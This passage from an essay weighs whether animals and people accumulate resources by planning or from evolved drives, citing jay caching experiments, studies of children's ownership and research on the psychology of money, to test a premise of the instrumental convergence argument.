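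Much of this is credible. The box-opening creature shows why a learner that can't plan would need the reward. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides also give a reason to expect the old rewards to persist in animals that can plan. They compare an evolving lineage to a ship that never enters dry dock, whose crew must make every improvement plank by plank while afloat. Selection likewise had to add planning to an animal already driven by those rewards, because it couldn't remove them and start again. On whether curiosity is a separate drive, Singh and colleagues note that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is useful.

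But the planner in the corridors had no such history and still gained enormously from curiosity. So selection may have maintained the drive in people all along because their planning is still poor, in which case it isn't a leftover. Both explanations fit the fact that people are curious, but they lead to different expectations about better planners. If curiosity persists only because of the order in which things evolved, a mind that could plan from the beginning would have no reason to acquire it. But if it persists because planners misjudge what they don't know, any planner with that weakness would benefit from it, whatever its history.

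### Does a drive show that the means is useful?

If natural selection produced a desire for some means, having it must have helped our ancestors. Tooby and Cosmides treat adaptations as records of past conditions: eyes show that our ancestors lived in light, and immune systems show that disease was a danger to them. An evolved desire to store food would likewise show that storing food helped them. This is some evidence for instrumental convergence from a process without foresight. Omohundro reasoned that resources would help a chess-playing robot. If people have an evolved appetite for resources, then resources did help our ancestors, whether or not any of them reasoned about it.

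The inference works only if the desire is an adaptation. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish adaptations from by-products and the effects of chance, neither of which had to be useful. They add that a correct description of an adaptation can't mention things that didn't exist when it evolved. Anyone who traces the wish for money to an evolved desire therefore has to say what older thing that desire was for.

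In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, even a true adaptation is an imperfect guide to how useful its object was. Very valuable acts tend to get a large *y*, so Samuelson and Swinkels aren't surprised that people have powerful urges to eat certain foods and to flee dangerous animals. But the best *y* corrects the creature's misjudgement in the cases where it is undecided, and the act's average value doesn't determine how large that misjudgement is. If animals enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it, courtship needs no pleasure of its own, however valuable it is. When nobody craves a useful thing, the reason may therefore be that its use was easy to see. Samuelson and Swinkels also describe a creature choosing between two options that are equally good on average. Its estimates are correct on average too, yet it does best if it dislikes one of the options. If the options are swapped, it does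 best if it likes something that is no better, on average, than the alternative, so a strong desire needn't mean that its object is valuable.

These models pose a problem for premise 2, the claim that people converge on money, power and knowledge by planning. In the models, selection adds a desire where creatures relying on their own judgement would have chosen badly. An evolved desire for rank would then be evidence both that rank was useful to our ancestors and that they were bad at working this out. It wouldn't show that people today are equally bad at it.

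### One goal, many people

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would tend to pursue the same means. If the doctor, the missionary and the gambler inherited the same appetite for resources, the single goal of reproduction shaped that appetite, even if they now have different goals.

As a rough calculation, suppose we don't know what share of all possible final goals a certain means would serve, and treat every share from none to all as equally likely. Our best estimate is then one half. If we pick a goal at random and find that the means serves it, the estimate rises to two thirds, and after three such goals it is four fifths. (After *n* successes and no failures, it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).) Three people who reasoned their way to money from three unrelated goals would justify an estimate of about four fifths. If they wanted money because of the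 same inherited appetite, they would count as only one success, and the estimate would be about two thirds however many people shared that appetite.

Tooby and Cosmides give a reason to think that people share such appetites. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If those genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set. So they expect complex adaptations to be nearly universal in a species, even when circumstances make people express them differently. If a desire has a single origin of this kind, we should expect to find it in every society.

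Even two thirds is probably too high, because reproduction is not a randomly chosen goal. A rival lineage might always leave more descendants, so no number is enough, and extra resources nearly always help. Many goals, including the coffee-fetching robot's, are not like that.

In some respects, however, a drive counts as more than a single observation. Our ancestors lived in many habitats, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that the environment a trait evolved in is a statistical summary of all of them. Singh and colleagues likewise searched for rewards that worked across all six arrangements of the boxes, and left each creature to learn its own arrangement. A desire that survived drought, plenty, forest and coast must have been for something useful in most of those conditions. Leaving descendants also involved many smaller tasks, such as escaping predators, feeding a family and keeping allies.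 A means that helped with most of these would probably help with other goals that involve similar tasks.

Other species could add evidence. Eyes have evolved independently over 40 times, according to *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. That is far better evidence that sight is useful than any number of human eyes. If a desire to hoard had evolved separately in several unrelated lineages, each would be a new case. The cases would differ in bodies and surroundings, but the goal would be reproduction in all of them. To learn about other final goals, we need agents that have them and choose their means by planning.

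Tooby and Cosmides doubt that even planning is free of our evolutionary past. To plan, a person must first decide what kind of situation they are in, and they argue that we sort new situations into categories that mattered to our ancestors. For example, a doctor who sees a colleague's promotion as a defeat may plan sensibly how to get promoted too, but the tendency to see the promotion as a contest may be inherited.

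## Do animals that store food plan for the future?

A Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, may hide a seed in October and dig it up as much as nine months later. We can't tell from watching it bury the seed whether it foresees the months when food is scarce or just likes burying seeds. Biologists call hiding food to eat later *caching*. They have studied it closely in birds of the crow family, because an experimenter can control how hungry the bird is, where it can hide food and what happens to the food afterwards.

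### Storing without foresight

An animal can prepare for the future without any idea of it. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, mention solitary wasps, which stock their nests with food. The wasps do this through a long, complex sequence of actions, and even a small change in the scene disrupts it. The paper also describes German warblers, some of which migrate southwest towards Africa and others west to Britain. Young birds bred in captivity headed in the same direction as their parents, wherever they grew up.

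Western scrub-jays, the birds in most caching experiments, seem to have a built-in urge of this kind. Nobody has to train them to hide food, and when they have no suitable food they hide stones, which are no obvious use to them later. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) studied hand-raised jays that lived at about 21°C with twelve hours of light a day, so they are unlikely to have learned to store food by living through a hard winter.

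Thom and Clayton describe separate drives to eat and to cache food. The drive to cache is fairly inflexible, and jays keep hiding food even when they get no feedback from recovering it. They seem to want to cache even when it no longer serves its purpose, although a jay that never gets its food back hasn't necessarily learned that the food is gone.

The amount a jay hides also depends on what it wants to eat now. Clayton and colleagues report that jays fed powdered peanuts, which they can't hide, afterwards hide less food overall, and especially fewer peanuts. A jay planning for future hunger would have no reason to hide fewer peanuts just because it had eaten some.

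Thom and Clayton also tested whether jays care when they will get the food back. Eight jays could hide mealworms, which spoil quickly, in three trays that came back after 1, 25 and 49 hours. The birds showed no preference among the trays. In a second experiment with a single tray and 20 worms, jays hid about 5.2 worms on average when the tray came back after 7 minutes and about 5.0 when it came back after 26 hours. A drive to store food would produce this indifference, since it doesn't require the bird to estimate the delay. But the birds may have failed to learn the schedule, so the result is only weak evidence for a drive.

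Jays look more like planners when they search for food they have hidden. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment that works like outcome devaluation in rats. Each jay had two trays, and hid peanuts in one half of each tray and dog kibble in the other half. It then recovered the peanuts from the first tray and the kibble from the second, which should have left only kibble in the first and only peanuts in the second. Next, the experimenters fed some of the jays powdered kibble, which made them prefer peanuts.

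The jays searched more in the second tray, and mostly in the half where the peanuts should still have been. Simple association would have led them to the first tray, where they had encountered peanuts twice, when hiding them and when digging them up. So they were acting on what they expected to find. A jay may hide food because of a drive and recover it by something closer to planning, much as different processes controlled two successive actions in Balleine and colleagues' rats.

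### A room without breakfast

The jays in that experiment wanted peanuts while they were searching for them, so their search served a present need. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, as Zentall (2025) states it in *Episodic memory in animals?*, nonhuman animals cannot anticipate a future event and prepare for it when the preparation serves a need they don't have at present. A young worker who saves for old age is preparing for a need of this kind.

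Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested the hypothesis in 2007 with eight western scrub-jays. Yong (2008) describes the experiment in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. Each cage had a room at either end. In the evening the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. They went without food overnight and then spent two hours of the morning in one of the end rooms. They always found breakfast in one room and never in the other. After three mornings in each room, the jays got whole pine nuts one evening and could hide them in trays of sand in both end rooms. They hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

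The jays had no chance to hide food in those rooms earlier in the experiment, so they couldn't have learned which room was better from digging up their stores. Science News' *Bird Plans* reports that they could eat their fill and still have nuts to hide, so hunger that evening is not an obvious explanation either. But they might have hidden nuts in one room because they had come to associate it with hunger, without thinking about the next morning.

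Raby therefore ran a second experiment in which the jays had breakfast every day, with peanuts in one room and kibble in the other. When the jays could hide both foods, they put more of each in the room that had lacked it. A jay that planned ahead and liked a varied breakfast would do this, but neither experiment showed what the jays expected to happen in the morning.

### Storing food they don't want yet

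Correia and colleagues, also in 2007, tested whether jays store food for a future appetite that differs from their present one. As Thom and Clayton describe the experiment, the jays could hide peanuts and kibble and recover them later. The experimenters gave them their fill of one food before they hid anything and their fill of the other before they recovered it, so the jays would later want the food they had no appetite for when hiding. On the first trial, the jays hid less of the food they had just eaten. On the second and third, they switched to hiding the food they would want at recovery.

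Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, report that the jays could provide for two different future desires despite a conflicting present appetite.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis objected to the claim about scrub-jays, arguing that the birds had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. The timing of the switch is also ambiguous. Even a planner would need a first trial to learn how the day goes, but the jays may equally have switched because recovering the food rewarded them for hiding it.

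### Two explanations without foresight

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) gives two explanations for these results that don't involve planning.

One explanation is *learning at recovery*. When a jay digs up food it wants, it remembers hiding it, and the success makes it more likely to hide that food in the same place again. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes an experiment by de Kort and colleagues that shows how this might work. Jays hid worms in one tray while a second tray was covered. The next day both trays were open, and for half of the birds the experimenter had moved the worms to the second tray. After two rounds of this, these birds preferred to hide food in the second tray, while the others kept to the first. Each group had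 only four birds.

The other explanation, suggested by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, is that jays have a built-in tendency to *spread stores evenly*. A jay with this tendency hides more of a food wherever it has found less of that food before. It would then lose less to a thief that raided only one kind of food. Wild American crows provide some support, since they carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the trees before hiding them. On this account, the jay has an evolved drive that includes a rule about where to store food.

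Even spreading fits both of Raby's experiments. Learning at recovery can't explain them, because the jays hid food only once, but it does fit Correia's results, where the jays changed their behaviour after getting food back. Amodio and colleagues conclude that the two explanations together cover all the published caching results. Planning covers them with a single mechanism, but we already have good reason to think that jays have an urge to hide food and that they learn from what happens to it.

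### A test that separates them

If one room never has breakfast, a jay that plans ahead and one that spreads its food evenly will both hide food there. Amodio and colleagues therefore had Eurasian jays visit three rooms in rotation over nine days, with food only every other day. A few hours after the last visit, the jays could hide nuts in all three rooms. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a jay that found food on the first day.

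| Room | Food on past visits | Next visit | Planner | Even spreader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, no, yes (days 1, 4, 7) | Day 10, no food | Hides food here | Hides less here |
| B | No, yes, no (days 2, 5, 8) | Day 11, food | Has no need to hide food here | Hides most here |
| C | Yes, no, yes (days 3, 6, 9) | Day 12, no food | Hides food here if it looks that far ahead | Hides less here |

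Nine jays took part in the study, but only six reached the final test in this experiment. Three of them hid almost the same number of nuts in every room (one hid 9, 8 and 8). Amodio and colleagues compared several statistical models, dividing a total probability of 1 among them. The model in which the room made no difference got 0.72, the even-spreading account 0.16 and the planning account 0.002. (Hiding equal amounts everywhere isn't what the even-spreading account predicts, since a jay that made up for past shortages would have put more in room B.)

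An earlier version of the test, in which peanuts alternated with macadamia nuts, had produced a similar result. Six jays reached that test too, but one hid nothing and another hid a single nut. The best model, with a probability of 0.997, included each bird's preference between the nuts and no effect of the room. No model that included planning had a probability above 0.0014.

The study found no planning, but this is weak evidence that jays can't plan. Each bird was tested only once in each experiment, so the study could rule out only very large effects. Visits lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's experiments, and the jays lived in a group and could see others using the same rooms. Wild Eurasian jays mostly store acorns and probably don't encounter food that is available only every other day, so a jay with some foresight might still have missed the pattern. But if jays can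 plan only when the pattern is stable, as it was in Raby's experiments, they can plan only in the conditions where planning is hardest to distinguish from spreading food evenly.

### A simulated jay that never looks ahead

Brea and colleagues wrote a computer model to find out how much of the jays' behaviour requires foresight. Their simulated jay has a separate hunger for each food, and it remembers what it hid, where, and roughly how long ago. It also stores a number between 0 and 1, called the tray's *pull*, for each combination of food and tray. The stronger the pull, the more likely the jay is to hide that food there. The jay is a model-free learner, so it acts on these stored numbers without predicting what will happen tomorrow.

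The pull changes in two ways. While the jay is very hungry for some food, the pull of the trays around it slowly rises for that food. In a simplified version of the rule, after *t* minutes of hunger,

new pull = 1 − (1 − old pull) × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* sets how slowly the pull grows. Suppose the pull starts at 0.3 and *τ* is 300 minutes, which is within the range that Brea and colleagues allowed. Three hungry mornings of two hours each add up to 360 minutes and raise the pull to about 0.79. In a room with breakfast it stays close to 0.3. The simulated jay then hides more nuts in the room without breakfast, as Raby's jays did, although it has no expectation of waking up there hungry. Because it has a separate hunger for each food, the rule can also cover Raby's second experiment. A jay that has eaten only peanuts is still hungry for kibble, so the room's pull rises for kibble.

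The pull also changes when the simulated jay tries to recover food. Seeing a tray makes the jay recall what it hid there, which reactivates the connections that led it to hide the food. A disappointment can therefore weaken the pull even days later. Each one removes a fraction of the pull, much as each failed trade lowered the stored value of the cancelled token, and finding fresh food moves the pull towards 1. This is how the simulated jay learns to avoid the tray whose worms disappeared in de Kort's experiment.

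For comparison, Brea and colleagues built a second simulated jay that is the same as the first except that it plans. It keeps a record of the trays it has seen, how hungry it was at the time and what it found. Before hiding food, it looks through the record for moments that resemble the present and replays what came next, up to six steps ahead. It then favours trays where the replay contains hunger or a successful recovery.

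Brea and colleagues simulated 28 published experiments with both the planning jay and the jay that never looks ahead. A run succeeded if the experiment's most important statistical tests came out significant, or not significant, as they had with real birds. With the original numbers of birds, the jay that never looks ahead succeeded in roughly half of the runs. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85–90% of the test results. The planning jay did no better overall. When Brea and colleagues removed the adjustable pull, performance fell only on the experiments that were supposed to show planning, so this simple mechanism accounted for the results that researchers had credited to foresight.

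Brea and colleagues adjusted the model settings separately for each experiment, which makes the match less impressive. When they used the same settings for all 28, the models couldn't reproduce how much the results varied across experiments. Replaying old episodes is also only one way to plan, and another planning model might fit the results better than both. The simulations show that jays could have produced these results without foresight, but real jays may still have some.

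Brea and colleagues mention that an attempt to repeat the breakfast experiments with six Canada jays did not reproduce the original result. They suggest that six birds may have been too few, since even their simulated jays often fail to produce a significant result in groups that small. That is a reasonable defence, but the original finding came from only eight birds, which is a reason for caution about it too.

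*Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) had the same problem. It began with eleven birds, and only four completed the training and both tests. Many of the others wouldn't hide both foods or stopped hiding food altogether. The study was about what jays remember when they search for their stores, so it doesn't help to decide whether they plan when they hide food. Brea and colleagues have proposed an experiment that they expect to distinguish their two models with a moderate number of birds.

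Nicola Clayton worked on Raby's and Correia's experiments and also co-authored the model that reproduces such results without planning. Yet *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) still cites research on the crow family as a reason to doubt that only humans can mentally project themselves into the past and future.

### What jays can tell us about people

On present evidence, jays have a drive to store food, and learning adjusts what they store and where. They may plan as well, but nobody has shown that they do. An animal can therefore build up a large reserve without working out that it will need one. The same could be true of people, so their accumulation of wealth isn't by itself evidence for premise 2, that they accumulate it by planning.

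It isn't evidence against premise 2 either. Jays are very distant relatives of ours, so their habit of hiding food gives little reason to think that people inherited a similar drive. People can also respond to news, while Brea's simulated jay has to be hungry somewhere, or find its stores intact or missing, before it changes where it hides food. A worker who reads that the state pension will be cut can start saving the same day, without ever having been old or poor.

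The worker's response shows that people can save by planning, but not that most saving comes from planning. The worker may have liked having money in the bank long before the news about pensions.

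## Are young children acquisitive before they can plan?

The worker's liking for money in the bank could start in early childhood. A two-year-old who screams when another child takes his bucket isn't planning what to do with it next week. If children want to get and keep things before they can plan for later uses, planning didn't create that desire, although learning may have.

The word "acquisitive" can mean three different things. A child may *want* an object now, *claim* it by treating it as his and resisting anyone who takes it, or *pile up* more than he can use. He can do one without the others. For example, a child can guard one teddy bear for years and never ask for a second. Of the three, piling up is the most like adults' accumulation of wealth.

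### The old dispute over an instinct

In 1890, the psychologist William James listed acquisitiveness among the human instincts. He wrote that very young children snatch at or beg for whatever pleases them, and that "me" and "mine" are among the first words they stress. He added that their earliest quarrels are about ownership, so parents of twins soon learn to buy two of every present.

The rest of James's evidence was about hoarding. Of a hundred students he asked, only four or five had never collected anything. A wood rat in an empty house had piled up nails, cutlery, tobacco and the parts of a watch, and a man in Boston had filled his rooms with worn-out saw blades, broken baskets and old hats. James thought a blind impulse must lie behind whatever reasons such a man had.

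But James thought the ordinary miser values gold for the power it gives, and would rather live poor with the power to live rich than lose that power. He was answering Mill, who held that misers come to want money for itself. If gold stopped being money, James wrote, these people would quickly get rid of it. So the best-known defender of the instinct expected ordinary misers to respond to a cancelled token as planners do.

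In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, McDougall called the desire for mere possession probably the most fundamental motive for accumulating capital, and wrote that it "knows no satiety". His evidence was that few people are content once they have enough to satisfy all their other desires. Hunting peoples who own only what they can carry were a problem for this view. He suggested that they may have less of the instinct, or that their wandering life may stop it from forming a habit. Since he allowed both explanations, it is hard to see how evidence from any people could have counted against his view.

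Beaglehole (1931), in *Property*, looked for an acquisitive instinct in insects, birds, rodents, carnivores and apes before he turned to people. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the concept, which he found "somewhat nebulous and over-simplified", and thought other psychological causes could explain collecting and hoarding. But he described the young child as a natural egoist, driven by impulsive needs, who learns only slowly from family, school and playmates to recognise what belongs to others. James and Beaglehole might therefore have predicted much the same behaviour from a one-year-old.

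Litwinski, in *The Psychology of "Mine"* (1947), explained keeping things by something close to planning. People keep a penknife after using it because they have learned that they may need it again. Even a small boy is selective about what he puts in his pocket. He ignores clothes and most food, which his parents provide, and collects things that mean something to him and are hard to get. This selectiveness counts against a blind impulse to take anything, but it doesn't require foresight, because the boy could be picking up whatever interests him at the moment. Litwinski also thought that a child can't have a real sense of "mine" before he has formed an idea of himself.

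A boy who fills his pockets is probably old enough to plan a little, so his behavior can't settle whether people acquire things by planning or from an evolved drive. Loewental (1976) reviewed whether possessiveness is innate and concluded that the best way to understand it is to follow its development in children.

### From grabbing to owning

By about 18 months, children distinguish "mine" from "yours". Hay and Ross, in *The Social Nature of Early Conflict* (1982), watched pairs of 21-month-olds in a playroom and found that they fought mostly over toys. Sometimes a child tried to take a toy from the other when an identical one was lying free, so buying duplicates, as James advised parents of twins to do, doesn't always prevent fights. A child who wanted as many toys as possible would have done better to pick up the free one. These children seem to have wanted a particular toy because another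 child was interested in it.

Two-year-olds can say which things at home are theirs and which belong to other family members. They may not need any idea of ownership to do this. Blake and Harris (2009) discuss the possibility that they simply associate objects with people, linking a certain cup with their mother much as they link a lead with the dog.

Protest is good evidence that a child recognizes a claim to an object. In *Young Children's Understanding of Violations of Property Rights* (2011), Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello had an actor take an object for himself or try to throw it away. The object belonged to the actor, the child or a third person. Both two- and three-year-olds protested often when the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more over a third person's object than over the actor's. This suggests that children defend their own things before they begin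 to apply a rule about property to everybody.

Some respect for other people's things may begin earlier. Petrowski, Kanngiesser and Friedman (2019) found that two- and three-year-olds giving something to another person tended to choose things that already belonged to that person. The researchers consider this limited evidence that two-year-olds respect ownership, but they also discuss another explanation.

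Children also have to work out who owns an object when nobody tells them. Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, found that three- and four-year-olds assume it belongs to whoever had it first, even if a second character has it later. Two-year-olds did the same, but only if the object lay between the two characters when the experimenter asked. One of the five experiments ruled out the possibility that children were just naming the character they first associated with the object. In another, children found it hard to give up the rule even with evidence that the first holder wasn't the owner.

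*First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, by Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues, reports two further experiments and concludes that children judge ownership by reasoning about an object's history, not directly from who had it first. First possession matters because it is usually the part of the history they can see. This conclusion moved Friedman away from a simple version of the view, held by some theorists, that children have a built-in rule of "first come, first served", which the earlier findings seem to suggest.

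Children take much longer to understand that property can change hands. Blake and Harris report that three- and four-year-olds were unsure whether a toy given as a present belonged to the giver or the receiver, although they did better when it came in a wrapped box. In another study they describe, only 65% of five-year-olds said that a buyer could take home what he had bought from a shopkeeper. Noles and Keil tested a wider range of transfers and found that seven- and eight-year-olds still favoured the first possessor, while nine- and ten-year-olds did not. A child who isn't sure that buying something makes it yours can hardly want money for what it buys, so an adult's reasons for wanting money must come later.

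### Valuing a thing because it is yours

Adults often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund tested it in *Are Adults Better Behaved Than Children?* (2001) by giving people objects and offering to swap them for others. They found the effect in university students and in children as young as kindergarten age, with no sign that it weakened with age.

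Those children were at least five, too old to show what happens before planning. Noles and Keil report that even two-year-olds overvalue what they are given. But in *Picture Yourself* (2016), Hood and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds didn't reliably do so. Children who had just made a picture of themselves valued their own toy above an identical one belonging to the experimenter. Children who had made a picture of a friend or a farm did not. This is roughly what Litwinski would have expected, since he thought that "mine" depends on an idea of oneself. A fixed appetite for objects shouldn't need a self-portrait to bring it out. (The effect also varies between societies, and Hadza foragers in Tanzania who live far from markets hardly show it.)

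Overvaluing what you own gives you a reason to keep it, but not to acquire more. Someone with a strong endowment effect turns down good trades, which makes it harder to become rich.

For *Possession in Humans* (1978), Lita Furby interviewed people from kindergarten age upwards about what possessions meant to them. At every age and in every cultural group, people's liking for their possessions and the control that possessions gave them were especially important. If children like owning things because it gives them control, the wish to own may be partly an early wish for power. But interviews are weak evidence about causes. A five-year-old who says that he can do what he wants with his bike may be explaining a feeling he had long before he could put it into words.

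### When do children start to save?

Babies of eight or nine months will pull a cloth towards them to get a toy lying on it. So children can, in the simplest sense, choose a means to an end well before they say "mine". But they can't yet prepare for a need they don't have at the moment, which was also the difficulty with the jays.

Suddendorf, Nielsen and von Gehlen tested whether young children can plan for a future problem in *Children's Capacity to Remember a Novel Problem and to Secure Its Future Solution* (2011). Children met a puzzle in one room without the tool to solve it. Fifteen minutes later, in another room, they could choose one object to take back. Four-year-olds picked the right tool more often than chance, but three-year-olds didn't. The three-year-olds could choose correctly when there was no delay, so they understood the puzzle.

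Saving is also unreliable at this age. In *Do Preschoolers Save to Benefit Their Future Selves?* (2011), Metcalf and Atance gave three- to five-year-olds marbles to use in one game straight away or keep for a better one later. The children saved more on the second attempt than on the first. Like the jays that changed what they hid after one round of recovery, the children may have foreseen the better game only after seeing how the session went, or they may simply have learned from having no marbles left.

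Children defend their own things by the age of two, and the first good evidence of planning for a later need comes at about four. The real gap may be smaller, because these tests also require memory and patience, and a three-year-old who has forgotten the puzzle will fail however well he can plan. But the tests would have to be wrong by more than about two years for this kind of planning to come first. Planning for later needs is therefore not what first leads children to want and claim things.

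There is no comparable evidence that children accumulate things before they can plan. None of these experiments found toddlers accumulating more than they could use, and most gave them no opportunity to. Beaglehole complained in 1931 that there were too few statistical studies of children's collecting. James's students could have started their collections at seven or eight, when they were already able to plan. If collecting does begin at that age, the timing is consistent with planning, a habit copied from friends or a drive that appears late.

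### Are toddlers only copying adults?

Adults often tell toddlers which things are theirs, which are their sister's, and when they must give something back. Perhaps children learn to say "mine" by copying the people around them, just as they learn to say "please".

There is some evidence that children learn the rules of ownership. *Late Emergence of the First Possession Heuristic* (2015) reports a study of 112 Kikuyu children in Kenya, aged five to nine, who watched videos of two women passing an object between them. Older children were more likely to say that the first woman owned it, but the eight- and nine-year-olds only did about as well as German five-year-olds. A control test confirmed that Kikuyu five-year-olds understood the videos. A delay of three years or more counts against the view that the rule is innate and appears early. Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) point out that seeing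 who holds an object is often misleading, since the holder may have borrowed it. Preschoolers deal with this by listening to what people say about who owns what, as we would expect if they were learning local conventions.

But the Kikuyu children were judging a case between strangers on a screen, so the result doesn't tell us whether a Kikuyu two-year-old gives up his own things more easily. Copying explains the quarrels much less well. Adults tell toddlers to give things back at least as firmly as they tell them what is theirs, so a child who merely copied adults should defend his sister's toys as readily as his own, and Rossano's two-year-olds didn't. Children probably do copy only the part of the lesson that suits them, but that means they already have a preference before they start copying.

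### Ownership as a truce

In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2022), the anthropologist Pascal Boyer argues that ownership comes from two evolved systems that are not specifically about ownership. One, which many species need, handles competition for resources, and the other handles cooperation for mutual benefit, as in sharing and trade. Together they respond to cues in a situation and produce the feeling that "this is hers" or "that isn't mine". Boyer rejects the ideas that ownership comes from social norms and that people have an unspoken theory of it.

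*Hawk–Dove*, a standard model of animal contests, shows why competition alone can lead to something like respect for ownership. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 4 points, and an animal that loses a fight is injured, which counts as −10 points. If both fight, each wins half the time and averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If only one is willing to fight, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither is, they average 2 each.

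Now suppose that every animal fights when it had the food first and gives way when it didn't. Each is the first holder half the time, so it averages 2 and never gets hurt. A newcomer that always fights gets 4 as the holder but −3 as the challenger, an average of 0.5. A newcomer that never fights gets 2 as the holder and 0 as the challenger, an average of 1. Neither does as well as the animals that follow the rule, so selection can maintain it without any of them understanding why it works. (In this simple version, the opposite rule, under which the holder always gives way, is just as stable. Something else has to explain why possession counts in the holder's favour.)

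Friedman (2023) calls Boyer's account ingenious and likes that it builds ownership out of parts that evolved for other purposes, but he doubts that it is right. The account requires people to track how strongly others are motivated to compete for each thing, which may take too much mental effort, and it may predict the wrong judgements about who owns what. Other critics question whether two simple systems can explain why an object's history matters so much, or why children often know a fairness rule for years before they follow it. In his reply, *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (2023), Boyer treats property norms as partly a product of this psychology. This is compatible with the Kikuyu result, since the same psychology could produce different norms in different places, but it makes the account harder to test on children who have already learned some norms.

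Even if Boyer is right, he has explained why people claim things better than why they accumulate them. An animal that follows the rule in Hawk–Dove keeps its own food and leaves other animals' food alone, but the rule doesn't make it gather a second meal. The competitive system must include some desire for resources, but how much is enough depends on what the animal needs and can defend. A toddler holding on to his bucket is therefore weak evidence against premise 2, the claim that people come to want money, power and knowledge by planning. It shows that people want some things and defend them before they can plan for later needs, but money is an unusual thing to defend, because its owner has to part with it to use it.

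## Do people want money only for what it buys?

A banknote is useless unless somebody else will accept it. The desire for money is therefore the hardest to explain as a simple evolved drive. Money appeared only about 3,000 years ago, too recently for natural selection to have built a desire for it, and people who grew up without it soon start using it when they move to a place that has it. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, point out that the desire for money is unusual among strong human motives because it has no obvious counterpart in other animals, unlike hunger, sexual desire and curiosity.

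In a commentary published with the paper, the psychologist Adrian Furnham doubted that the desire for money is so strong, since money often works poorly as an incentive in jobs and makes many people anxious. Lea and Webley answered with an experiment from 1953. Patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could, which was about 45 seconds. With strong urging, and sometimes hypnosis, they managed about 75 seconds. When the experimenter offered them five dollars to beat their own record, they managed about 110. The experiment shows that money can motivate people but gives little evidence of why, since the patients may have wanted the five dollars only for what it would buy.

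### Tool and drug

According to what Lea and Webley call *Tool Theory*, people want money only because, and only to the extent that, they can exchange it for other things. On this view, money is a tool like a screwdriver, and explaining why people want it requires no special psychology.

According to *Drug Theory*, money also triggers motives that evolved for something else, without providing the benefit they evolved for. Saccharin triggers the taste for sugar in this way. Male grayling butterflies will chase a cardboard disc as if it were a female, and people cry over characters in novels. Lea and Webley think money works as novels do, through what people know about it rather than through their senses.

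Lea and Webley suggest that money triggers two existing motives. One is a liking for trade, which they derive from *reciprocal altruism*, the practice of helping unrelated individuals who will return the favour. People with many exchange partners were safer, so selection may have made exchange enjoyable in itself. Money would then give people the feeling of a trade even when they have nothing to gain from one. The other motive is play. Children like small objects that they can hold and carry, and coins fit that description. Lea and Webley therefore expect people to manage money less well when it is only a number on a card or in an account.

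The tool and drug theories of money don't correspond to planning and evolved drives. Lea and Webley classify Allport's account of means that become ends as a drug theory, along with B. F. Skinner's idea that money becomes attractive in itself by being paired with many different rewards, but both accounts describe learned value. Lea and Webley also say that someone who wants money to gain status is using it as a tool. So even if they prove that money is more than a tool, the rest of its appeal could come from a drive, from learning or from a norm.

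### Getting the value of money wrong

Suppose prices rise by 4% in a year and a worker's pay rises by 2%. The worker can now buy about 1.9% less. If prices stay the same and pay falls by 2%, the loss is almost identical. A worker who minds the pay cut much more than the inadequate raise has *money illusion*, which means responding to the amount of money and not only to what it will buy.

Money illusion, the tendency to judge money by its face value rather than by what it can buy, is common. Lea and Webley cite experiments and surveys that found it, and examples from borrowing, investing and giving to charity. They argue that a pure Tool Theory, which holds that people want money only for what it buys, can't be right if money's appeal doesn't match its usefulness.

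I think money illusion, the tendency to judge money by its face value rather than by what it buys, is weak evidence that people want money for itself. People also measure value in money, and inflation changes the size of that unit, so they can misjudge value without craving money. Eldar Shafir and colleagues, whose survey study Lea and Webley cite, explain money illusion in much this way, as the result of people struggling to work with nominal and real value at once. One of Lea and Webley's examples supports this explanation. They write that the value of child support payments by absent fathers in the United States has fallen, partly because judges and lawyers suffer from money illusion. Judges don't receive the payments, so a craving for money can't explain their mistake.

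The same objection applies to a test proposed by two commentators, Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace. If money is partly a drug, people should overvalue things that resemble money but buy less, such as air miles. In one British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth £7 to £12. In New Zealand, the median offer for 1,000 points was NZ$50, although the points would save only about NZ$12.50 on a cheap ticket. Lea and Webley welcomed the result. But few people know what an air mile is worth, and guessing too high would produce the same overpayment.

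People can also misperceive money. Children tend to overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. Britain switched to decimal currency in 1971, and adults there remembered the same coin as larger under its old name than under its new one. A decade of inflation had reduced the coin's value since the change. Lea and Webley think money's special status interferes with perception in these cases. If so, that status seems to come from experience, because people remembered the coin as larger under the name it had when it bought more.

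### When a currency dies

People often resist new forms of money. British newspapers were furious when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983, and Americans largely rejected a dollar coin introduced in 1979. Lea and Webley conclude that people become attached to the notes and coins themselves.

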